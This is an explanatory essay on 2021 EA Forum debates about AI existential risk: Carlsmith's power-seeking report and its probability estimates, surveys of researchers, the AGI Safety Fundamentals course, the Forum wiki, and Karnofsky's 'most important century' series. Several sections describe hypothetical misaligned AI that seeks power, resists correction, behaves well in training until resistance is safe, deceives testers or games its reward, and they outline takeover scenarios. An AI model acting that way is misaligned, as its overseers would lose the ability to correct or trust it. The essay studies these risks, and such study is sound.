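# AI discussion on the EA Forum in 2021: the "most important century" series, new courses and the growth in funding

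## The EA Forum and its debate about AI risk in early 2021

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good with money and careers. The causes its members support include fighting malaria and other diseases in poor countries, improving the treatment of farm animals, preventing pandemics, and reducing the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Many of those who work on pandemics and AI hold some version of longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. Longtermists pay special attention to existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, because the loss would affect everyone who might have lived later.

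The EA Forum is the movement's main public discussion site. In 2021 it was run by the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that also organised the movement's conferences. Anyone could open an account and post, and much of the content resembled working papers, with researchers releasing drafts and then arguing about them in the comments. Readers vote posts and comments up or down, and the sum of the votes is called karma. Karma helps to decide how long a post stays visible on the front page. Users who have collected a lot of karma cast heavier votes, so a score measures approval weighted towards established users.

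Authors often cross-post, publishing the same text on a second site where it has separate comments and a separate score. For writing about AI, the second site was usually LessWrong, an older forum about human reasoning whose readers had discussed dangerous AI since its early days. The Alignment Forum is smaller and more technical, and only approved members can post there directly. Readers of those two sites mostly assumed that AI was worth worrying about. On the EA Forum, authors also had to persuade readers who cared most about global poverty or animals.

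### The case for worry

The debate was mainly about misaligned AI, meaning AI systems that pursue objectives their makers did not intend. Work to prevent this is called alignment. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) argued that humans shape the planet because they plan, learn and cooperate better than other species do, and that there is no reason to think the human brain, which has to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts, is the upper limit. If engineers build machines that plan better than people, a machine with almost any objective will have a reason to gain power and keep it, since money, computers and freedom from interference help with nearly everything. If its objectives are wrong, it will also have a reason to resist correction, and perhaps to behave well until resistance is safe. Nuclear contamination is also hard to clean up, but it does not resist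 being contained. In a later summary, Carlsmith compared developing such AI to building "a second advanced species" that people do not yet understand and may not be able to control.

This is a reason for concern but not a proof. Carlsmith himself thought the popular comparison with chimpanzees, whose fate now depends on humans, was far from conclusive, because chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people will control much of the process that produces AI. Some researchers have tried to show mathematically that agents with many different goals will seek power. The philosopher David Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* raises five challenges to such theorems.

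### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith worked at Open Philanthropy, the largest EA-aligned funder in 2021, on a team that investigated the beliefs behind its spending. In his 2025 post *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he recalled a summary of the team's hypotheses: "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad." On 28 April 2021, he posted *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, which addressed the last of these, on the Forum and asked for feedback. Holden Karnofsky's series on the most important century also drew on the team's research.

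The argument concerns what Carlsmith called APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". Such a system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans based on a model of the world, and that model is reasonably accurate about what the system would gain by holding power over people. Carlsmith set out six premises about the period up to 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming all the earlier ones were true.

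| Premise | Probability, given the rows above | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
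| This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The two 40% estimates lower the total the most. One concerns the difficulty of alignment. Carlsmith expected that a system with fully reliable objectives would be very hard to build, but he thought developers might not need one, because they could limit what a system can do and because ordinary testing would expose many faults before release unless the system was actively deceiving them. The other concerns the step from a trillion dollars of damage to the loss of everything, which he noted is a very large one. A trillion dollars is about six times the damage from Hurricane Katrina, and he thought it possible, though far from certain, that the world would respond effectively after damage on that scale.

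Multiplying is the correct way to combine such numbers, even when the steps are not independent. The probability that two things both happen equals the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first, and the rule extends to any number of steps. But these conditional probabilities are hard to estimate. Carlsmith's 40% for disempowerment, for instance, is the probability he would give if he already knew that the systems existed, that companies had deployed them, and that they had done a trillion dollars of damage, not his overall forecast that AI will disempower humanity. People find it hard to imagine learning all that and to revise their other beliefs accordingly. The result is also sensitive to the inputs. Raising both 40% figures to 60% increases the product from 5% to almost 12%. In his replies on the Forum, Carlsmith said that low-end and high-end inputs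 gave results from about 0.1% to 40%, and that his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

### The objection to multiplying

Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its pessimism about AI, objected in the comments on the Forum post. He wrote that putting 5% on catastrophe means being 95% confident that there won't be one, which seemed to him like a lot of confidence. He asked what the world would have to look like, if catastrophe really were coming, for a careful study to conclude that it was. Carlsmith replied with the example of a man called Bob, who has been wrong in 99 predictions out of 100. He argued that Bob's next prediction should get a low probability, even if it turns out to be right.

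Bensinger suspected a "multiple-stage fallacy", and his colleague Nate Soares developed the objection that November on LessWrong. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares (2021) argued that someone who wants to look reasonably uncertain will give each step a probability near one half. Whatever the subject, six such steps give 1 in 64, about 1.5%, and three give 1 in 8. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two. Soares added that a forecaster who supposes that the first one or two surprising steps have come true should suspect a common cause behind the whole chain and raise the later probabilities sharply. He also applied the method to humanity's survival. If survival requires twenty years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture, a cautious person might give these 50%, 75% and 60%, which makes the chance of survival 22.5%.

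Carlsmith had anticipated part of this. His appendix contains a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which also multiply to about 5%. He granted that catastrophe could occur even if one of his premises failed, which made the product a lower bound, and he was inclined to add a percentage point or two to account for this. But he replied to Soares that some claims do need many things to go a certain way, and that the skill lies in splitting an argument where it actually divides. He also doubted that humanity needed all three conditions to survive.

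Soares's numbers seem to support Carlsmith here. For the same three-premise version, Soares gave probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. So the format does not force a low estimate. It may well lower the estimate of someone who hedges at every step, but most of the gap between 5% and 77% comes from disagreement about how soon AI arrives, how hard alignment is, and whether societies learn from a near miss. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a page on the Forum's wiki, later presented the dispute as one over whether a catastrophe requires every condition to hold or can result from any one of several.

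Carlsmith later raised his estimate. In his exchange with Soares, he was already considering a higher probability for the step from a trillion dollars of damage to full disempowerment, because he now saw the two as more closely linked. In May 2022 he added a note to the report raising his overall estimate for 2070 to above 10%. In November 2025, as he left Open Philanthropy to help the AI company Anthropic design the character of its models, he wrote of a "double-digit" probability that AI destroys humanity's entire future. That statement has no end date, so it does not show that his estimate for 2070 had risen further since 2022.

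### Two surveys of researchers

Bensinger's comment also contained a testable factual claim. In 2017 he had predicted that at least 80% of the AI safety researchers at five leading organisations assigned a probability of more than 10% to a permanent and drastic loss of value because of unsolved technical safety problems. When he repeated the prediction under *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, another reader offered to bet against it, but Bensinger ran a survey instead.

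Between 3 and 26 May 2021 he contacted about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and two university centres in Oxford and Berkeley, along with some who had recently left OpenAI. Forty-four (38%) replied. He asked how likely it was that the overall value of the future would be drastically less than it could have been, first because humanity had not done enough technical safety research, and then because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The median answers were 20% and 30%, and the means were about 30% and 40%. Individual answers ranged from about 2% or less to 98%. Among the safety and strategy researchers who named one of the five organisations, 11 of 19 (58%) gave more than 10% on the first question, short of the 80% he had predicted.

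The median of 30% and Carlsmith's 5% are answers to very different questions, so the gap between them does not show that he was far out of line with his field. Bensinger set no deadline and did not restrict his question to AI systems that seize power. One respondent pointed out that "drastically less than it could have been" might even cover a wonderful future that falls short of a still better one.

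Nearly two thirds of the people Bensinger contacted did not respond, and no respondent gave DeepMind as an affiliation. The population surveyed was also unusual, since people who think AI may end the world are more likely to take a job trying to prevent it. Forum commenters recognized that this self-selection does not settle which way to correct the figures. If differences of opinion about AI are mostly noise, the field has attracted people who overestimate the risk, but if some people are quicker to spot a danger, those who joined the field early may be the better judges. Bensinger worried that EA writers were instead understating their estimates in public to avoid sounding like cranks.

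A week after Bensinger published his results, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021) published *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, which addressed a different question. In August 2020 they had written to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, of whom 75 (56%) replied. They asked them to suppose that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe and to say how it had probably happened, so the answers don't measure how likely a catastrophe is.

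The survey described five scenarios. In the first, a single hostile system quickly becomes capable of taking over the world, as in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. In the second, many AI systems that have learned to seek influence fail together. In the third, which is slower, AI pursues goals that are easy to measure instead of the ones people care about. The other two are deliberate misuse of AI and a war made worse by AI. The median probability was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five, and 20% for "other scenarios". Respondents disagreed sharply, and every scenario received a probability of 70% or more from at least one of them. They also had little confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. Of the respondents, 69% said they now thought the *Superintelligence* scenario less likely than when they entered the field.

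Clarke and colleagues concluded that researchers should examine the neglected scenarios in more detail. Replying to a comment on LessWrong, they acknowledged flaws in the survey's design, above all that the scenarios could overlap. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* has 159 points on the Forum and 70 on LessWrong, whereas Bensinger's results have similar scores on the two sites, 80 and 66.

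### How the wider movement ranked AI

Specialists were a small part of EA. The best evidence for the movement as a whole is a regular survey by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, in which respondents rate causes on a five-point scale from "no resources" to "top priority". In the *EA Survey 2020*, the latest before Carlsmith's report, global poverty had the highest average rating. AI risk came second, about level with research into which causes to prioritise. The rating for AI risk had risen since 2015, while that for global poverty had fallen. People more deeply involved in EA gave more support to longtermist causes in general.

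AI has since caught up with global health and poverty. The newest published results come from the 2024 survey, which about 1,850 people answered. Ballan reported in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* that around 70% rated AI risks a top or near-top priority, and about as many gave global health and poverty the same rating. AI was the single top cause for 35%, and global health and poverty for 30%. But when Rethink Priorities asked respondents to divide up the movement's resources, they gave 35% to longtermist causes and nearly 37% to helping people in the near term. Only highly engaged respondents clearly favoured longtermist causes, by 39% to 30%.

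Some of the rise may reflect a change in who took part rather than people changing their minds. Rethink Priorities warned in its 2020 results that averages also shift when people who care about poverty drop out and people who care about AI join. Roughly 3,000 people rated the causes in 2022, over a thousand more than in 2024.

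## A course and a wiki for newcomers to AI safety

In 2021, someone who found arguments like Carlsmith's convincing and wanted to work on the problem had no obvious place to start. The usual advice was to read the Alignment Forum or talk to researchers. But the forum was a stream of blog posts, and a beginner could not tell the important ones from the half-finished ideas. Researchers had no time to explain the basics to everyone, and many beginners were too afraid of looking foolish to ask. Some cities had reading groups, but in Cambridge, England, newcomers could not follow the group's discussion and did not return, while experienced members kept having to explain the same concepts. Many people in EA also thought that donors had more money for this work than the available trained people could use.

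The online course AGI Safety Fundamentals and a wiki on the EA Forum were attempts to organize the material on AI safety. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can reason about as wide a range of problems as people can.

### From a reading group to a course

In November 2020 Richard Ngo, a doctoral student at Cambridge and former research engineer at DeepMind, discussed the reading group with Dewi Erwan of EA Cambridge, the local effective altruism group, and offered to write a curriculum. They first tried it with ten leaders of AI safety groups around the world, who could pass it on. From January to March 2021, Ngo and the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger each took five of them through seven weeks of readings.

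Ngo then heavily revised the curriculum, and in late May EA Cambridge opened applications for a second round. Erwan expected about 50 applicants and got about 260, perhaps partly because many people were under lockdown. EA Cambridge accepted 168 participants and found 28 facilitators to lead the discussions.

The organisers ranked participants by their knowledge of AI safety, skill in machine learning and career stage, and put people of similar rank in cohorts of about five. Each cohort met by video for an hour and a half every week in July and August, after about two hours of reading. Facilitators kept the conversation on the subject and supplied background, but did not lecture. Many participants said that the weekly meeting made them do the reading. Participants could then spend about ten hours over four weeks on a capstone project of their choice, such as a short piece of research.

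### What the course taught

The version Ngo published in October 2021, for a third round in early 2022, began with an optional week on machine learning. Week 1 covered what AGI would be and when it might arrive. One reading was Rich Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which argues that general methods using a lot of computation have repeatedly beaten methods built on human knowledge of a problem. Ngo's point for safety was that people may therefore build AGI while knowing very little about how it thinks.

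Week 2 divided the alignment problem into outer and inner alignment. Outer alignment is the problem of specifying a reward that captures what the designers want. The readings included many examples of systems that had earned high scores without doing the intended task. Inner alignment is the problem that a system trained on the right reward may still learn the wrong goal, if that goal earned the same reward during training. A participant from the first round objected that the readings assumed AGI would have large-scale goals. Ngo agreed and added part of Carlsmith's report to address this.

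In week 3 participants read about how misaligned AI might cause a catastrophe, for instance by behaving well during training to avoid correction. The next two weeks covered remedies. Week 4 was about methods of learning from people: imitating them, inferring their goals from their behaviour, or training a second model to predict their judgements and using its predictions as the reward. The last method later became a standard part of training chatbots.

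The weakness of all these methods is that people cannot give good feedback on work they cannot check. Week 5 therefore turned to breaking hard tasks into easier ones. OpenAI researchers had trained a model to summarise passages of a book and then to summarise the summaries, so that a person could judge each step without reading the whole book. In iterated amplification, a person working with several AI assistants answers harder questions than the person could alone. Researchers then train a new assistant to imitate the whole team, and repeat the process. In debate, two AI systems argue against each other and a person picks the winner, in the hope that exposing a false claim is easier than defending it.

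Week 6 introduced interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, and MIRI's attempt to describe intelligent agents mathematically. The last week of readings covered AI governance, the study of the policies and institutions that could help the world handle advanced AI. In the summer round, governance cohorts replaced the final three weeks with their own short curriculum. In November 2021 *AI Governance Course* announced a full track, which organisers at the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) had designed with Ngo's help. The 11-week track combined readings, discussions, guest speakers and a project, for people who until then had found no broad introduction to the subject.

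### What the evaluation can show

About 120 of the 168 summer participants (71%) attended at least three quarters of their discussions, and 83 (49%) returned the feedback form. Respondents gave the course 8.5 out of 10 when asked whether they would recommend it. The projects scored 6.6 and the written exercises 5.7. Many participants were still confused about inner and outer alignment, iterated amplification and debate, which were central to weeks 2 and 5. About half had not changed their minds about AI risk, while 42% had become more concerned and 5% less.

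On a single form at the end of the course, respondents estimated that their chance of pursuing a career in AI safety had been 57.5% before the course and was now 68%. The organisers preferred this to using the application forms, because applicants had a reason to exaggerate their interest. That is a fair point, but asking for both figures at the end introduces other biases. People who have just spent more than thirty hours on a course may remember themselves as less committed than they were, and may want to please the volunteers who taught them.

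The average also leaves out half the participants, because 85 did not return the form. If their plans had not changed at all, the average rise would have been about 5 points. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how much of even that rise the course caused, since people who apply for a course in AI safety are often moving towards the field already. One participant expected that they would have read most of the material eventually anyway, but thought the course had brought the most valuable readings forward by months or years. The organisers turned away about 90 applicants. If they had chosen among the borderline applicants by lottery, they could later have compared the careers of those they admitted and those they rejected.

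A useful result also counts as a failure in the average. One participant, after considering AI safety on and off for five years, concluded that it was the wrong career for them. Learning that from a part-time course takes much less commitment than learning it from a job. The evaluation gives good evidence that people wanted such a course, attended it and liked it, but only weak evidence that it changed what they did next.

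### From the course to BlueDot Impact

Two programmes went beyond an overview and prepared people to do research. The Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) taught engineering skills in Berkeley. The EA Forum Wiki's *AI alignment* page still lists its calls for applicants, from November 2021 for a three-week camp in January and from May 2022 for a second camp in August. SERI and Hubinger set up the Machine Learning for Alignment Theory Scholarship (SERI MATS) to help people who already knew the arguments start their own research.

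Some researchers doubted that the course was needed, because they had taught themselves from the original papers and believed that anyone suited to the work could do the same. This may be true of a few people, but even they lose time hunting for the right papers, and may never hear of some. Others worried that the course would advertise AGI and inspire more people to build it than to make it safe. The organisers answered that most applicants wanted to work on safety, and that everybody had heard of AGI after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The second answer can't justify a decision made in 2021, when nobody knew that ChatGPT was coming.

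Erwan and Jamie Bernardi, who had run the Cambridge reading group, went on to found BlueDot Impact, which took over the course and has introduced thousands of people with technical backgrounds to alignment. About 75% of its students finished, compared with as few as 20% on large open online courses. The comparison favours BlueDot because it selected its students, while anyone can join an open course. People regularly told the organisers that the course had raised the level of conversation in job interviews at leading alignment organisations. BlueDot mainly measured its success by the jobs, further study or projects its graduates went on to. Its founders acknowledged that they could not know which of those steps people would have taken without the course, a limitation shared by the 2021 evaluation. The syllabus also changed with the field, and a later version dropped the mathematical study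 of agents that MIRI had pioneered.

### Tags become articles

Readers of the EA Forum could already tag posts by subject. In *Our plans for hosting an EA wiki on the Forum*, Aaron Gertler (2021), who worked on the Forum for the Centre for Effective Altruism, announced that many of these tags would also become encyclopedia articles. A reader who clicked on "AI alignment" would find a definition, a reading list and every post with that tag. Gertler complained that anyone looking for a simple definition often had to dig up a blog post from 2012 or ask somebody.

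Pablo Stafforini wrote most of the articles, with a grant from the EA Infrastructure Fund. He began with about 150 one-sentence stubs for volunteers to expand. In *External Evaluation of the EA Wiki*, Sempere (2021) put the project's cost at $51,200 over two grants, and some of that money paid for an assistant.

Earlier EA wikis had failed, and an anonymous commenter on Gertler's announcement asked why people should not improve Wikipedia instead. It had far more readers and editors, was available in many languages, and would expose EA writers to opposing views from other editors. Gertler replied that Wikipedia was too strict about which subjects deserved an article, and would not have accepted terms such as "patient philanthropy", the idea of investing money now in order to give more later. Its rules also made it hard to pay writers. When Vipul Naik sponsored articles on EA topics, Wikipedia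 banned his top editor and its moderators halted the project. Stafforini had edited Wikipedia for 17 years and had spent a few months trying to add EA material there, with disappointing results. He still thought that improving its coverage of EA was one of the most valuable things a capable person could do full time, but that it was not the right place for a comprehensive EA encyclopedia.

The reader largely accepted this but had a second objection, about upkeep. Gertler had guessed that volunteers alone could keep the wiki running on 15 to 20 hours a month. The reader, who had watched an employer's internal wiki decay, was sure this was far too low, because information goes stale and every new article adds to the work. Gertler answered that an article on longtermism seldom becomes wrong, unlike a company's wiki, which does as soon as a password changes. But he thought the wiki might need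 three hours a year for each of 500 articles, or 125 hours a month, to flourish. Stafforini granted that most specialist wikis fail, but gave about a 65% chance that he would either work on this one full time for at least five more years or find a suitable replacement. The reader replied that they worried less about finding a motivated writer, since the Centre could always hire another, than about whether the Centre would keep paying for one.

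### The search for editors

Gertler hoped that a month of prizes would create a habit of editing. In *The EA Forum Editing Festival has begun*, posted on 7 April 2021, he asked readers to tag old posts and expand the many wiki articles that were still one sentence long. AI already had its own section in the index because there were so many articles about it. If there had been only one article on AI, he would have put it among the other global catastrophic risks.

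Views of wiki pages rose from about 4,400 between 1 January and 24 February to about 16,700 between 1 April and 24 May, according to *The EA Forum Editing Festival is over!*, which Gertler published at the end of May. Some of the increase came from an older EA reference site, which lost about 4,000 views while the Centre was redirecting some of its visitors to the wiki. Almost all the edits to articles came from Stafforini, his assistant and one volunteer, Michael Aird. Sempere later counted 2,142 edits by Stafforini, 734 by Aird and 49 by the next most active person.

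### The AI pages in 2021

Gertler created the EA Forum Wiki's entry on the AI Alignment Forum in December 2020 with one 84-character sentence, which described the site as a forum for technical research on alignment. On 21 February 2021 Stafforini added 1,402 characters, mostly the site's launch dates and a long quotation from its founders. The same day another user, Ryan Carey, added the name of the older forum the site had replaced. The wiki depended on small contributions like Carey's, but his is the only one of the entry's first ten versions that did not come from Gertler, Stafforini or Stafforini's assistant.

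Other pages changed purpose. The first version of *AI alignment* was a tagging instruction, which reserved the label for posts about aligning AI with human interests and about whether that goal was "worthwhile, achievable, etc." Stafforini replaced this with a definition of alignment as research on how to align AI systems "with human or moral goals". The new sentence reads more like an encyclopedia, but it no longer tells newcomers that people disagree about the goal, and it doesn't explain what should happen when human and moral goals conflict.

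Readers could also request articles. In the thread *Propose and vote on potential EA Wiki entries*, Aird asked for a page on the "alignment tax", the extra cost of building an aligned AI system rather than an unaligned one, because he wanted a clear definition to link to. Stafforini wrote the page from a talk and a summary of it, and invited Aird to add anything missing. Aird also proposed an entry on technology races, though he wondered whether drawing attention to the idea might do harm. Stafforini already had a draft about AI races.

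The wiki also had overlapping tags for AI risks, AI safety and AI alignment, and nobody was sure how they differed. Rob Bensinger, who ran the 2021 survey of safety researchers, suggested dividing the subject into technical work, forecasting and strategy. He also proposed "prepotent AI", a recent term for AI that would transform the world as much as humanity has and that humanity could not stop. Stafforini agreed that the term fitted better than the alternatives, but did not think a wiki should promote a term that few people used. Another user objected that making every tag an article created extra writing, because a post may need three labels where a reader needs only one explanation.

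### The wiki since 2021

By the autumn of 2021 Stafforini was losing motivation, and his working week had fallen from 35 hours to 20. He and Max Daniel, who had written the case for the second grant, commissioned Nuño Sempere to judge whether the project should continue. In the year to October 2021 the wiki had about 68,600 page views averaging 77 seconds each, or almost 1,500 hours in total. Stafforini worked on it for between 1,040 and 1,800 hours a year, so he spent about as long writing as everyone else spent reading. Sempere thought this was a poor trade, because Stafforini was more experienced than most of his readers.

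However, time on the page is an imperfect measure, because a reader might glance at an article for twenty seconds and then spend ten minutes on a post it lists. Several users said the lists were what they valued. Sempere concluded that the wiki was probably worth funding, but almost entirely because of its potential.

It did not become much more, at least on AI. Stafforini stopped working on it, and in the first half of 2026 the articles on AI alignment, AI governance and AI forecasting had all last been edited on 22 July 2022. Even that date makes them seem more current than they were. Stafforini's assistant made the last changes to the alignment and forecasting articles four minutes apart, each time adding 16 characters and removing 40, which looks like tidying rather than revision. The reader who had worried about upkeep was right, since the reading lists stop before ChatGPT, but Gertler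 was also right in that the definitions have not become false.

The tags have lasted better than the articles. Forum users were still adding the *AI alignment* tag to new posts in February 2026. But the first two posts on the tag's page were reviews of alignment research from 2019 and 2018. The third was Ngo's curriculum from October 2021, which now opens with a warning that its outline is out of date.

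## Karnofsky's argument that this could be the most important century

In July 2021, during the second round of the course, Holden Karnofsky began publishing a series of posts on why AI might matter more than anything else EAs were working on. Karnofsky had co-founded GiveWell, which looks for charities backed by strong evidence, mostly in global health, and was now co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy. The series ran until September on his blog, Cold Takes, and on the Forum, where he posted a roadmap to its 11 parts on 3 September.

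Karnofsky wrote the series partly out of frustration that Open Philanthropy was making very large decisions about money and talent based on a belief that nobody had written down in one place. In the interview *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, he explained that its researchers had turned parts of the belief into technical reports, but most were too dense for an ordinary reader and it wasn't obvious how they fitted together. He also hoped that a public version would attract critics who could find the flaws.

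In *The Most Important Century*, Karnofsky (2021) thought there was a good chance that technology developed this century would lead to a world in which humans as we know them no longer drive events. He also thought that whatever drove events instead would build stable civilisations across the galaxy, lasting billions of years. He had no firm view on whether this would be good, but it mattered to him because it could go many different ways and people alive now might affect the outcome.

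### From the galaxy to PASTA

Karnofsky began with the distant future. His main example was "digital people", meaning conscious people who exist as software. They could be copied, run at different speeds and live in any virtual environment, which would make it much easier to settle other star systems. Such a society could also be extremely stable, for better or worse, because whoever controlled the environment could use it to entrench their power.

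Many readers doubt that software could be conscious. Karnofsky borrowed a thought experiment from the philosopher David Chalmers, in which someone replaces your neurons one at a time with digital devices that fire in exactly the same way. You would never notice a change, because your brain would reach all the same conclusions. This shows that you would still call yourself conscious, but it doesn't quite prove that you would be, and Karnofsky concluded only that software probably could be conscious. The rest of his argument doesn't depend on this conclusion.

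Plenty of people would accept all this as a possibility for the year 100,000. To argue that it could happen much sooner, Karnofsky first argued that the world cannot simply continue as it is. If the world economy grows by 2% a year, in 8,200 years it will be 1.02⁸²⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10⁷⁰, times its present size. The galaxy contains roughly 10⁷⁰ atoms, so every atom would have to support an economy larger than today's world economy. This is not strictly a proof, because value is not made of atoms, but it is hard to imagine what such an economy would consist of. And 8,200 years is less time than has passed since the first civilisations. Growth must therefore slow down, collapse, or speed up and reach its limits sooner, though the arithmetic does not show which is most likely.

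The argument that economic growth could speed up rests on a feedback loop that Karnofsky thought had driven most of economic history. More food supports more people, more people have more ideas, and better ideas produce more food. *The "most important century" blog post series*, his summary of the whole argument, gives a toy example. Eight people with 8 units of food have one idea each, and each idea raises output 1.5 times. Output rises to 8 × 1.5⁸, or 205 units, which feed 205 people, who have 205 ideas. The loop broke a couple of hundred years ago, when population growth levelled off and extra resources made people richer instead of more numerous.

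PASTA, the "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement", would repair this feedback loop. Money would buy more AI scientists, who would make more discoveries, which would bring in more money. Karnofsky thought that progress people expect to take 100,000 years could then take ten years, or even one. If the AI systems were misaligned, people would have just as little time to notice and correct the problem.

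The toy example greatly exaggerates growth. In the next round, 205 ideas would multiply the food supply by about 10³⁶. Discoveries also tend to get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, so growth keeps accelerating only if the number of AI researchers rises fast enough to compensate. Standard growth models predict explosive growth once machines fully automate innovation. But Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy, who examined whether the world economy might grow by more than 30% a year before 2100, concluded that both explosive growth and stagnation were plausible.

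Karnofsky ended the series with a "call to vigilance" rather than a call to action, because many of the things people could do about the prospect of PASTA this century might make matters worse. He advised readers to take actions that looked good under almost any assumptions, and otherwise to put themselves in a position to help later.

### How the forecasts worked

So a great deal depends on when PASTA might arrive. Karnofsky drew mainly on three numerical forecasts.

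The simplest was a survey of AI researchers led by Katja Grace, which asked when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A minority of respondents got a slightly different question and gave much later dates, which suggests that many had not thought hard about it. Karnofsky also doubted that people who build AI were the right ones to ask, just as one wouldn't rely on solar or oil companies alone to forecast climate change.

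Karnofsky based his own numbers mainly on Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors forecast, which starts from the amount of computation a human brain performs. Cotra assumed that transformative AI would need a model of about that size or somewhat larger, and estimated how much trial and error it would take to train one. This depends heavily on the task, since each attempt takes more computation if the model has to work for a long time before getting feedback on whether it succeeded. Her most demanding anchor is the computation performed by all animal brains over the course of evolution. She then projected how quickly computing would get cheaper and algorithms more efficient, and how much companies would be willing to spend, to forecast when somebody could afford the training run.

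Davidson's semi-informative priors are based on almost nothing except how long people have been trying to build AI, how much effort they have put in, and the fact that they have not yet succeeded. The method comes from an old puzzle about how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if you know only that it has risen every day so far. In the textbook solution, after n years of failure, the chance of a first success within the next m years is m/(n + m + 1). Counting from 1956, when AI research began as a field, gives 65 years of failure by 2021, so the chance of success in the 15 years to 2036 is 15/81, or 19%. Davidson thought this was too high, because the same formula gives a 50% chance of success in the very first year, and he started from much lower odds. He also tried counting researchers' time and computation instead of years. Both have been growing fast, so a large share of all the effort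 ever made will come in the next few decades, which raises the estimate.

| Forecast | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | over 10% | about 50% | about two thirds |
| Survey of AI researchers | about 20% | about 50% | about 70% |
| Biological anchors | over 10% | about 50% by 2055 | about 80% |
| Semi-informative priors | 8% | 13% | 20% |

These are Karnofsky's readings of the reports, and they measure slightly different things. They are also forecasts of the technology alone. To estimate the chance that this is the most important century, he added two more steps in *Forecasting transformative AI*. He gave at least a 50% chance that, if transformative AI arrives, humans will soon stop being the main force in world events, and at least a 50% chance that, if that happens, whatever replaces them will be able to create a stable galaxy-wide civilisation. Two thirds times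 a half times a half is about 17%, near the bottom of the 15–30% he gave for this being the most important century "in one sense or another". He therefore thought the claim was more likely false than true.

### A very low starting point

Even 15% is a high probability for a claim of this kind. The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of the EA movement, argued in *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?* that any given century is very unlikely to be the most influential, because there are so many. Karnofsky worked through a version of this argument. Humans have existed for between 500 and 50,000 centuries. If the future is about as long as the past, the chance that a century picked at random is the most important is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, which he thought possible, the chance falls below 1 in 10 million. He said this was close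 to what had once been his biggest hesitation about the idea.

He answered that ours is not a century picked at random. If humanity has a 10% chance of launching a galaxy-wide civilisation in the next 100 centuries, each century has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the one in which this happens. He admitted that this was still about 100 times too low for his purposes. To get from 1 in 1,000 to 15%, a person would need evidence about 175 times more likely to appear if the claim were true than if it were false. Karnofsky pointed to other signs that the present is unusual. For example, the world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history, and programmable computers are less than a century old.

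One critic on the Forum replied that Karnofsky never connected these signs to the conclusion. The critic argued that a century can be unusual without transformative AI being likely in it, and that Karnofsky did not show that fast economic growth makes it likely. This objection seems right about the growth charts but fails against Davidson's forecast, because the length and intensity of the search for AI plainly bear on when it will succeed. Replacing Karnofsky's two thirds with Davidson's 20% for 2100, and keeping the other two steps at 50%, gives 5%. That is well below 15–30% but far above 1 in 10 million. Most of the gap between MacAskill's starting point and Karnofsky's arises because MacAskill counted centuries and Karnofsky counted years of AI research.

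### What "most important" means

The same critic's main complaint was that Karnofsky never defined his central term. Showing that this century is the most important requires a measure of importance and a way to compare centuries, and the series has neither. The word "could" in its main claim is also vague, since the 15–30% appears only later and in passing. A vague claim is easy to agree with because each reader can choose the version they find convincing. As an example, the critic cited Karnofsky's statement that, in the scheme of things, his view was the same as that of someone who expects settling the galaxy to take 100,000 years. That period spans 1,000 centuries, although the series was supposed to be about a single one.

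Karnofsky had partly answered this objection in advance. His two-part claim describes events that will either happen or not, and he wrote that he had chosen the phrase "most important century" as a wake-up call and would still think the general idea was right if he turned out to be wrong about the phrase itself. The critic considered this an evasion, because Karnofsky kept using the phrase and in early 2023 was still writing about how governments could help with the most important century. The objection succeeds against the title but weakens the practical conclusion much less. Someone deciding whether to work on AI safety needs to know whether PASTA is coming soon and might go badly, and can decide without knowing whether this century will matter more than later ones.

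The critic also accused Karnofsky of claiming to have examined the idea as rigorously as possible and then arguing for it informally. A commenter objected that Karnofsky was describing the mindset he tried to bring to strange ideas, not the standard of his blog posts. The critic replied that Karnofsky was having it both ways, since readers would trust him for having thought about it so carefully and then forgive any vagueness because these were only blog posts.

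Another disagreement was about whether the lack of expert support counted against Karnofsky's claims. He said that no expert consensus supported or contradicted them, because no field studied the question. Open Philanthropy had paid outside reviewers to look for fatal flaws in several of the reports, and he came out of the process more convinced. The critic cited an observation by the economist Philip Trammell about long arguments made of many plausible steps. If sceptics give up at different steps, believers can always say that most people who know the argument reject any particular sceptic's objection. But when so many people give up somewhere, or never start, that is still some evidence against the conclusion.

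### Biological anchors as bounds

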